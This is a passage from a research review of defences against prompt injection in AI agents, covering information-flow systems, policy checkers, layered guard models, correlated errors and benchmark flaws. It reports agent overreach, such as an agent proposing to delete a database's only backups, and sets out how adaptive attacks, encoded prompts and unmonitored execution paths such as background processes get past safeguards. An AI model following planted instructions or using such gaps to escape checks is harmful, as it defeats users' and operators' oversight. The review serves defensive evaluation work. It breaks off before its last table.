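AG means "at every step of every path". The rule therefore forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data, which would rule out the three-line program for the plumber's invoice. The model checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model receives a description of it and tries again. If the rule instead required the user to confirm such transfers, the second attempt could add a confirmation step. CaMeLoT treats loops as able to run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

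### FIDES and its labels

An agent can't plan some tasks before it has read anything. If the user says "do everything on my to-do list", the agent has to read the list to know which actions to take. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, and uses labels to limit what the model can do next.

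Each piece of data has one label for trust and another for confidentiality. When the system combines data, the result keeps the restrictions on every input. A summary of a trusted and an untrusted document is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

FIDES hides untrusted text behind variable names, much as the dual-model pattern does, but the planning model can open a variable. If it does, its whole conversation counts as untrusted from then on, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as transfers. To avoid this, the planning model can ask a quarantined model a question about the hidden text and see only a yes or no. A policy may accept that answer because it lets the attacker control only one bit.

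Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed.

| Domain | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

When domains are weighted by their number of tasks, this is a fall from about 82% for the unprotected agent to about 52% for FIDES. Attackers reached their goal 152 times against the unprotected agent and never when the label checks were on. Without those checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and following the instructions in it.

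Many of the banking failures were intended, because the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. By the team's count, the planning model has to see some of the content in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but in 5% of the office tasks. A better model doesn't remove this limit, though OpenAI's o1 raised completion in the travel domain from 41% to 68%.

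The labels in this test were unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no attack could arrive in a field labelled as trusted. A company labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. If it wrongly marks a shared folder as trusted, the software will treat any attack in that folder as trusted too.

The policies used with FIDES didn't check the arguments of tool calls. An agent that decided to pay a plumber before reading anything untrusted could still send the money to an account number from a forged invoice. FIDES can enforce a rule that the account number must be trusted, but that rule would also block payment to an account number from a genuine invoice.

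Opening variables can also be expensive. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared CaMeL and FIDES on 17 tasks for agents that operate a computer's desktop, with five attempts per task. The model calls cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

### Progent, and who writes the policy

CaMeL and FIDES both require a developer to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a separate module between an existing agent and its tools. The module compares each tool call with a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the invoice example, one rule could allow a transfer of up to £300 to the plumber's account on file. If no rule allowed sending mail, the agent couldn't forward the inbox.

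These rules differ for every request, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. Because this model reads tool results, an attacker could try to make it loosen the rules. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that settles questions of logic, to check whether each revision would allow any call that the old rules blocked. Revisions that would do so need approval, and the rest take effect immediately. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of revisions needed approval.

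Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved usefulness. But in its default configuration, Progent automatically approved every change that loosened its rules, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% figure therefore reflects how well a language model writes rules without the safeguard against bad revisions. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. On ASB, a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions made them look relevant to the task, and the researchers doubt that a person could have spotted them without knowing which tools to trust.

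*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. The solver can prove that one set of rules is stricter than another, but not that either is right.

In the tests reported by *CapLite*, Progent let through 676 attacks, compared with CaMeL's 20. Progent also completed 40.6% of tasks under attack, while CaMeL completed roughly 29%. The choice between them depends on how much harm a successful attack would do, and CaMeL is probably the better choice for a bank transfer.

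### Asking the user

All of these designs can ask the user to approve a blocked action, but people tire of such requests and start approving them out of habit. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call this confirmation fatigue and measure how many requests labels can prevent. Their baseline agent asks before every consequential action, as coding assistants like GitHub Copilot commonly do. They compare it with three agents that ask only when an action fails a label check.

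The table shows their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini. Prudentia is their own improvement on FIDES. The first column of numbers counts requests only on tasks the agent completed.

| Agent | Approval requests in total | Tasks completed with no request |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
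| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The last column also changes how to read the earlier comparisons. Kolluri and colleagues argue that tests of CaMeL and FIDES counted a task as failed if it needed approval, but let the undefended agent take any action without approval. If the undefended agent had to ask permission in real use, it too would finish few tasks on its own.

Prudentia asks the user for fewer approvals by telling the planning model the policies, so the model can avoid plans that would break them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an emailed to-do list with ten items takes one approval instead of ten. But one careless approval then covers everything in the email, including any planted instruction.

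The study comes mostly from Microsoft researchers testing Microsoft's own designs. It involved no actual users. The team assumed that people would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one, so the study measures how often an agent would interrupt someone, not how well that person would decide. In the forged invoice example, a request that shows only an amount and an unfamiliar account number gives the user little basis for a decision. Kolluri and colleagues suggest also showing the data's labels and where the data came from. Users would be much less likely to approve the payment without scrutiny if they were warned that the account number came from an email and differs from the one paid last time.

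### Checking answers instead of actions

When an assistant only answers a question, there may be no consequential tool call to block. Software can still check parts of the answer.

Running code is the most direct way to check a model's output. AlphaCode 2 ran candidate programs to filter them, and the same method works for simple claims. If an assistant says that £180 for labour and £60 for parts come to £250, one line of code shows that the total is £240. Developers write tests for longer programs, but these cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

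To check a factual claim, the system can retrieve a source and compare it with the answer. Ordinary code can confirm that a quoted sentence appears word for word in the source. Judging whether the source supports a paraphrase requires interpreting meaning, which usually takes another model, so the result is no longer deterministic. The retrieved page is also untrusted and may contain instructions for the judging model.

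A third method is to prove that an answer follows from written rules. Suppose a plumbing firm promises a refund if a repair fails within 30 days. A developer can write this rule as a logical formula, and a solver can check whether "you are owed a refund" follows from the facts of a case. The solver won't make a mistake in the logic, but a language model usually has to turn the customer's complaint into those facts. If the model records 20 days when the customer said 40, the solver will conclude that the firm owes a refund when it doesn't.

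CaMeLoT has a similar weak point when it converts a user's request into requirements for the plan. A model proposes the requirements from a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code rejects any that are malformed or refer to invalid tools. A requirement that passes these checks can still misstate what the user wanted.

### Which actions do the checks see?

A check on tool calls can't stop an action that doesn't pass through it. Companies often install a gateway, a program that inspects traffic between an agent and its tools. But a coding agent that can run shell commands can send a file to a stranger with a single command, and that traffic doesn't go through the gateway.

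*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) tests whether an agent's actions can bypass a safety check. It lists 15 paths by which an action can take effect and eight options for where to put a check, one of which is to have none. The tool first analyses a product's source code to predict which paths the product can check. It then replays 15 fixed actions through a real agent program, with no language model involved, while a sensor in the operating system's kernel (its core) records what happens. An action that appears in the kernel's record but not in the product's log has bypassed the check.

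| Where the check sits | Paths it always checks, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the web protocol HTTP | 1 |
| Gateway that also handles local tools | 3 |
| Inside the agent's own software | 5 |
| In the operating system's kernel | 13 |

These figures come from analysing the designs. In some set-ups, a check can cover a few more paths if the developer connects it suitably. Five paths, including background processes that outlast a tool call and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler, escape every check outside the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues classify CaMeL, FIDES and Progent as working inside the agent's own software, but they relied on documentation and didn't run them.

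The 15 replayed actions used only four of the paths. With permission checks inside the agent plus a gateway, the system checked all seven tool calls but let the other eight actions, including file writes, credential reads and network connections, go ahead unchecked. ActPlane, the one kernel-level product tested, did much worse than the 13 paths in the table would suggest. It missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls, because it monitors only some kernel events.

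The two set-ups share few gaps, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining checks at different levels, though they tested each one separately. They stress that they measured coverage, not protection, because a check can inspect an action and still allow it under a bad policy.

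## Are several layers safer than one?

Combining checks at different levels, as Toyoda and colleagues recommend, can stop more attacks than any one check. But the gain is often much smaller than expected from their separate error rates, because an attack that gets past one check is more likely than average to get past the next. Each check also adds false alarms, delay and maintenance.

### Multiplying error rates

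Suppose three stages screen every input, each misses 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent. An attack has to get past all three, so the chain misses only 0.1³ = 0.1% of attacks. Now suppose 5% of attacks get past all three for a shared reason, perhaps because none of the stages works well in the attacker's language. The chain then misses at least 5% of attacks, fifty times as many. If each stage still misses 10% overall and its other mistakes are independent, the remaining attacks add only about 0.01 percentage points.

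Shared failures can also be partial. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two stages that read the same input. If the stages miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, the pair misses

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each stage misses 10%, the pair misses 1% of attacks when ρ is 0, 2.8% when it is 0.2, 4.6% when it is 0.4, and 10% when it is 1. A moderate correlation therefore removes much of the benefit, though the second stage still helps if it catches anything that the first one misses.

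False alarms also accumulate. If each of three stages independently flags 1% of harmless inputs, and any flag blocks the input, the chain blocks about 3% of harmless inputs (1 − 0.99³). If the stages tend to flag the same harmless inputs, the chain blocks fewer of them and inconveniences fewer users.

As with a detector that checks every tool result, a sanitizer's mistakes affect long tasks most. If a sanitizer leaves 95% of tool results usable, all ten results remain usable in only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of ten-call tasks. Adding a second sanitizer with the same success rate and independent mistakes would lower this to 36%. Yu and colleagues saw a loss of this kind when they added CheckTool to ParseData and the number of AgentDojo tasks their agent completed fell from 62 to 44.

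### Why most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a detector far more accurate than DeepResearchGuard's input stage raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct.

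Real guard models can have much higher error rates. On *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones, one of the better balances between the two errors. At these error rates, if one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about one in 1,000 flagged requests would be an attack. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than benchmark prompts, so the real proportion may be higher.

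A second stage can reduce false alarms if the system blocks only what both stages flag. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates, and independent mistakes, checks everything the first one flagged. It would flag 98 of the 99 attacks but only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless requests, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a similar two-step check. However, when both detectors must flag a request to block it, an attack has to evade only one of them. Blocking whatever either detector flags leads to fewer misses but more false alarms.

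### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

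Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli uses

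n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and φ = 0.391, n is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

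Kohli estimates that ambiguity in the items explains at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

Other studies found similar results on different tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it with the same wrong answer.

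A panel can do better than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that a panel of 21 judges beat every judge in it, even though the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 across families.

These figures suggest that a developer should avoid using the same model family for both the base model and the guard. Suppose the base model fails to refuse 10% of attacks and the guard misses 10%. With a correlation of 0.53, 5.8% of attacks would get past both, compared with 4.1% at 0.34 and 1% if their failures were independent. Choosing a guard from another family would help, but the two models' failures would still be far from independent. These correlations come from labelling products, so the correlations for attacks could be quite different.

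Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers tended to overrate less accurate models, especially those from its own company. This happened because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A guard could make the same error when checking answers from a model in its own family. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for separate guardrails but concedes that their independence is hard to ensure, since models from different companies can share training data and evaluation methods.

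### Seven safeguards on one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how real safeguards fail together. They protected Vicuna-7B with seven: two filters for unusual text, two linear probes, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, a system prompt encouraging refusal, and a vote over altered copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM. An automated attacker then searched for fluent prompts that got past the defences, first one at a time and then in combination. Without any defence, it succeeded 74% of the time.

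The "predicted" column below is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker had beaten every safeguard separately.

| Safeguards | Attack success, predicted | Attack success, measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One text filter and the vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

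The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Without it, the other six safeguards combined were only 7 percentage points better than the best single one, less than half the predicted gain. None of the four pairs tested did better than the stronger safeguard in it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard on the same 800 prompts from this attacker. The guard model blocked 786, one probe blocked 30, one text filter blocked 7, and the other probe and the other filter blocked none. But the filter that blocked none of these prompts had stopped every prompt with a gibberish suffix. A developer can therefore learn little from the number of layers without knowing which attacks each one can stop.

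The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, but this may be due to Vicuna rather than the safeguards. When the attacker ran twice against Vicuna with no defence, it succeeded on much the same requests both times (a correlation of 0.62). No two safeguards had failures that were measurably more correlated than that. Some harmful requests seem to get past Vicuna easily whichever safeguard is used, so a base model with better safety training might help more than another layer. Shen and colleagues and Pratap and colleagues also found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence.

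Vicuna is an old model with weak safety training. Far fewer attacks succeeded on Llama 2, which refuses more readily, but the prediction was again too optimistic. Attacks got past the six safeguards 6% of the time, compared with a predicted 1%. Even the guard model's effectiveness depended on the attacker. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, got past Vicuna's guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

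### Semantic Quorum Assurance

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) propose a panel that accounts for shared failures when reviewing AI agents' planned changes to a company's cloud systems. In one of their examples, an agent that needs disk space finds a backup folder named "active". The agent mistakes the contents for backups in progress and proposes to delete them, but they are the database's only restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, so ordinary access checks would allow it.

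The system handles a proposed change in four steps:

1. Software scores the risk, based on factors such as how many systems the change affects and whether anyone could undo it.
2. It selects two, four or seven validators, with more for riskier changes. These are language models from different families with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The software won't pair validators whose past mistakes were too highly correlated.
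3. Each validator reads the proposal and the evidence for it, then votes. Votes from more reliable validators count for more.
4. Software makes the change only if the weighted approvals pass a threshold and no validator with a veto has confidently objected.

He and Yu tested this on 370 proposed changes, with five runs each.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
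| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. Giving the validators different roles mattered, as did using different models. When every validator had a generic role, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes.

These results suggest that a varied panel can catch many mistakes, but the comparison favors it. The single-model panel used a small, fast model, while the full system also had access to two frontier models. He and Yu also compare their panel with an agent that checks its own plan rather than with one good independent validator, so it isn't clear how much the extra validators add.

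The scenarios were synthetic, and He and Yu labelled them themselves. They estimated the correlations from only 100 other scenarios across three kinds of system. Only 30 of these were unsafe, about ten for each kind, so the estimates are very rough. In a simulation where the validators' failures were fully correlated, the panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes. The tests measured ordinary mistakes rather than attacks on the validators, which have to read text that an attacker may have written. He and Yu acknowledge that prompt injection remains a risk.

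### When one stage confuses the next

A chain of safeguards can also fail in ways that none of its stages does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their safeguards 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard, but the full stack refused 83. The system prompt and the vote both changed what the model was processing, so the probes read altered activations. On a second set of harmless prompts, the stack refused 398 out of 400.

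Rewriting can cause similar trouble. A guard model usually learns from unaltered prompts and answers, but after a rewriting stage it may receive a paraphrase, an email with sentences missing, or a payment request with the payee's name replaced by "PERSON_1". Its published error rates don't cover such text.

Adding harmless text to a guard's input can change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson et al., 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each query. The passages didn't make any query less harmful, but they reversed the guards' verdicts on 10.9% of queries on average. In 72% of these reversals, the guard had been right without the passages. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24% of queries.

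When the guards classified answers instead of queries, the passages reversed 8.4% of verdicts. Of 150 reversals checked by hand, 64% had gone from right to wrong.

On harmless queries, two-thirds of the reversals were corrections. The most likely explanation is that ordinary encyclopedia text pushes a guard toward answering "safe", whatever the query. A single passage caused many reversals, and adding more passages had little further effect.

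She and colleagues tried two remedies. More reasoning reduced one model's reversals by only 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on answers. Telling models to ignore the passages made reversals somewhat rarer in several cases, but for four of the five models judging queries, a larger share of the remaining reversals were mistakes.

It may be better to check the user's query before retrieval and check the retrieved text separately. Answers are harder to check separately, because some are harmful only in context.

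Stage order matters for other reasons too. A gibberish filter should run before a paraphraser, which may turn a gibberish suffix into fluent instructions that the filter would let through. A check that the payee matches the user's request should run before a privacy mask replaces the payee's name, unless the check can look up the placeholders. Decoding should probably come before classification. *TRACE* tested prompts that attackers had encoded, for example in Base64, and PolyGuard-8B's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was only 30% on the resulting answers.

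### Keeping a guardrail up to date

A guard model also becomes less effective as attackers find new techniques. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, updates its guardrail using attacks that the guardrail missed.

Staff learn of new jailbreaks from customers, internal testing and published research. Software also looks for groups of at least 30 similar conversations that are unlike the guardrail's training data. Once a person confirms a problem, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easier ones. It then trains a new version of the guardrail on these and the examples kept from earlier rounds. The new version replaces the old one only if it handles the new threat well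 and hasn't become much worse on earlier ones.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, so Sangfor's staff took over.

The table compares the original guardrail with the version trained on each threat.

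| Threat | Attacks caught, before | Attacks caught, after | Harmless prompts flagged, before | Harmless prompts flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 43% | 99% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97% | 98% | 67% | 1.7% |

The original guardrail caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks only because it blocked most role-play, including two-thirds of the harmless prompts. A rewriting stage that gave prompts an unfamiliar style might similarly lead the guard after it to block harmless prompts.

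The results are impressive for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but they come from its developers. The 16 hours also exclude the time before anyone notices an attack, and the automatic search could miss an attacker who sends only a few prompts. The system handles single requests and single exchanges, but not longer conversations. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step partly to stop attackers from poisoning the training data.

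A company that uses such a guardrail in a chain would have to test the whole chain after every update to the guardrail. The new version may make different mistakes, and more of them could be mistakes that the other stages also make.

### Delay

In tests by He and Yu, the median delay was 1.45 seconds with two validators, 2.36 seconds with four, and 4.12 seconds with seven. The validators ran in parallel, but a larger panel takes longer because the system has to wait for more responses. Each check cost between half a cent and 8 cents.

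A few seconds hardly matter for an occasional database change. But if an assistant put ten tool calls through such a panel, the checks would add 15 to 41 seconds to the task. A small guard model should be much faster, and checking only consequential actions, as MAS-Guard does, would also save time.

Slow checks can also weaken security if, as in MAS-Guard's layer between agents, a message goes through when the time limit runs out.

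### When is another layer worth adding?

The best argument for layering is that defenders can't predict which attacks they will face. A guard model that stops 97% of one attacker's attempts may stop far fewer of another's, and a second layer might catch some of the rest. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports that a panel of judges placed after a safety classifier caught attacks that earlier layers had missed.

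The argument against layering is that it can create false confidence. A developer who multiplies the layers' error rates may give an agent more access than its defences justify. A customer who sees that a payment has passed three checks may not look closely at the account number, even if all three checks would accept a forged one.

Layers that work in different ways are less likely to share a weakness. If a classifier misses the planted instruction in the plumber's email, a second classifier might well miss it too, but a rule against sending mail would still protect the inbox. An allow-list of accounts would probably add more protection against a forged invoice than a second classifier or the mail rule would.

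Developers can test whether a layer is worth keeping by attacking the whole chain with and without it, and counting how many harmless requests each version refuses. Most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers would fail this test. Adding six safeguards to the guard model lowered attack success from 3% to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%.

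## How far can the published results be trusted?

A developer learns little from attacking a whole chain of safeguards if the attacks are weak. Most published attack success rates come from fixed lists of attacks that predate the defence, and the rates often rise sharply when someone designs attacks for that defence. Defences that restrict an agent's actions have held up better so far, but few people have attacked them seriously.

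### Fixed lists and attackers who adjust

A filter can reduce the attack success rate to 0% on a fixed list by recognising wording that the listed attacks happen to share. That result does not measure how well the filter stops attacks that are worded differently. Average success rates also understate the danger, because an attacker who finds one email that works can send it to every user of the same assistant.

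*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the strongest existing attack on AgentDojo's office tasks succeeded 11% of the time against an agent using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back.

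*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

Even an attacker with few resources can raise attack success substantially. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model six rounds to improve each planted instruction and told it only how often each version had worked. On a GPT-4o mini agent, attack success rose from 0% to 28% against the detector PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have looked excellent in that test.

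The average attack success rate also depends on a benchmark's mix of tasks. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded 43% of the time when the user spelled out the action and its details. It succeeded 64% of the time when the details came from a file, as with the plumber's invoice, and 88% when the user left the choice of action to the content, as with "do everything on my to-do list". A benchmark with few tasks of the last kind will therefore report a lower average.

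An adaptive test can also be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated 13 defences against deliberately altered inputs, such as images, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Similar caution applies to the adaptive tests of the CommandSans and PISanitizer sanitizers, which their own designers ran.

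### Two firewalls and four benchmarks

*Indirect Prompt Injections*, an October 2025 study by Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, tests a simple defence and uses its success to criticise the benchmarks. The defence places two "firewalls" between an agent and its tools, both of which are ordinary language models with a prompt and no extra training.

The minimizer reads the user's request, the tool's description and the proposed call, and removes private data that the tool doesn't need. The sanitizer reads each tool result along with the user's request, and rewrites the result to leave out anything that looks like a planted instruction. In the plumber's invoice example, the sanitizer would clean the email and the minimizer would check what the assistant sends to the bank.

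The table shows AgentDojo results with GPT-4o. The CaMeL figures come from earlier published results, which the team could not fully reproduce.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

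The sanitizer alone matched CaMeL's attack success rate and completed many more tasks. The minimizer helped mainly when an attacker wanted private data, but it also removed details that the tools needed.

The sanitizer reduced the completion rate on ordinary tasks by about nine percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that failed more often with it. They found that it had deleted something necessary in only two, and they blamed the agent for the other seven. But the agent had done better on those seven without the sanitizer, so the rewriting may still have contributed.

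The study's results don't quite support its claim of perfect security on all four benchmarks it used. Attack success fell from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench, which simulates conversations with users, and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent's basic attacks. On ASB it fell from 68.8% to 16.3%. The team explains that ASB counts some harmless-looking tool calls as successful attacks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the benchmarks are too easy, not that two prompts have solved prompt injection. They tested this in AgentDojo's Slack domain with three rounds of increasingly difficult attacks. In the last round, a language model with information about the defence could revise each attack ten times. Over the three rounds, the sanitizer's cumulative failure rate rose from 0% to 12.5% and then 30%, while PromptArmor's rose from 8% to 72% and then 75.5%.

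#### Flaws in the benchmarks

Some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the user's task needs. In one, the planted text replaces the items and amounts on a bill the user wants to pay, so the agent can't complete the task even if it ignores the attack. Some of the scoring is also too strict. When the user asks the agent to send someone a summary, the benchmark requires exactly one new message in that person's inbox, so an agent that sends the summary and a second message fails.

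Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved AgentDojo's planted text so that it no longer replaced necessary content, and changed the scoring to check what the agent had achieved instead of counting messages. An undefended GPT-4o then completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%. These corrections show that AgentDojo had understated how useful agents remain under attack, but they don't make its attacks any stronger.

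The correction to ASB was much larger. The benchmark added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen it, then counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success without a defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Some of the improvement that Progent and other defences show on ASB may therefore reflect how easily attacks succeeded in the original set-up. ASB also gave full marks for usefulness to an agent that called every available tool, and InjecAgent doesn't measure usefulness at all. The team recommends against using either benchmark's figures in future.

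AgentDojo's tasks are also too predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence that fixes the plan in advance can therefore look more useful on AgentDojo than it would be in practice.

### Comparing defences under the same conditions

Separate papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own model, tasks and attacks. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences with the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 13 datasets that include question answering, summarization and code. The attackers' goals included adding phishing links and advertisements to the answers.

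In the table, usefulness is an average of the datasets' own scores, with a maximum of 1. SecAlign++ is a model trained to resist injections. The last four defences are detectors that block documents they classify as contaminated.

| Defence | Usefulness, no attack | Attack success, standard attack | Attack success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 0.74 | 4% | 86% |
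| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 22% | 58% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.58 | 7% | 21% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 0.66 | 25% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer looks like the best choice under the standard attack, but the adaptive attack got past it 86% of the time. The PISanitizer paper, which Geng also led, reported attack success rates of at most 4% in its own adaptive tests. The set-ups differed, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on which adaptive attack a team tries. Attention Tracker stopped nearly all attacks, but it blocked so many clean documents that it would be useless for most purposes.

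Defenses that did well on one kind of task often did poorly on another. DataSentinel scored 0.99 for usefulness on short questions but 0.08 on finding a paragraph in a long document, where the undefended model scored 1.0. PISanitizer cut attack success from 42% to 7% on AgentDojo but did not reduce it on WASP, a set of web pages with planted instructions (37% without PISanitizer and 38% with it). On AgentDyn, PromptArmor cut attack success from 40% to 1%, but the agent's usefulness under attack fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

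Geng and colleagues also tested planted text that gives a false answer to the user's question. This is similar to the forged invoice, because the attacker wants the model to do what the user asked, using false information. The attack succeeded 81% of the time with no defence, 82% with PromptArmor, 67% with PISanitizer, 44% with DataSentinel and 1% with Attention Tracker. However, Attention Tracker's usefulness score on these questions was zero even without an attack.

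### Do architectural defences escape the problem?

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent restrict an agent's actions with software outside the model, so an attacker can't succeed just by persuading the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call such defences "out-of-band". They warn that most of the evidence for these defences comes from fixed lists of attacks, as did the evidence for the detectors that later failed. They know of some exceptions, including adaptive tests by Progent's designers, but they know of no standard, independent test across several systems.

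They propose a protocol for such a test, in which the attacker knows the policy and can adapt to it. The attacker may target the agent, the labels on the data, or the user who approves actions. Testers measure attack success and report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much delay and computing the defence adds. The protocol covers both AgentDojo and ASB, although ASB would need the corrections described above.

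Their first run tested only Progent, on three AgentDojo domains with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks per domain and one adaptive attack, aimed at the language model that writes Progent's rules. The table shows attack success averaged over three repetitions.

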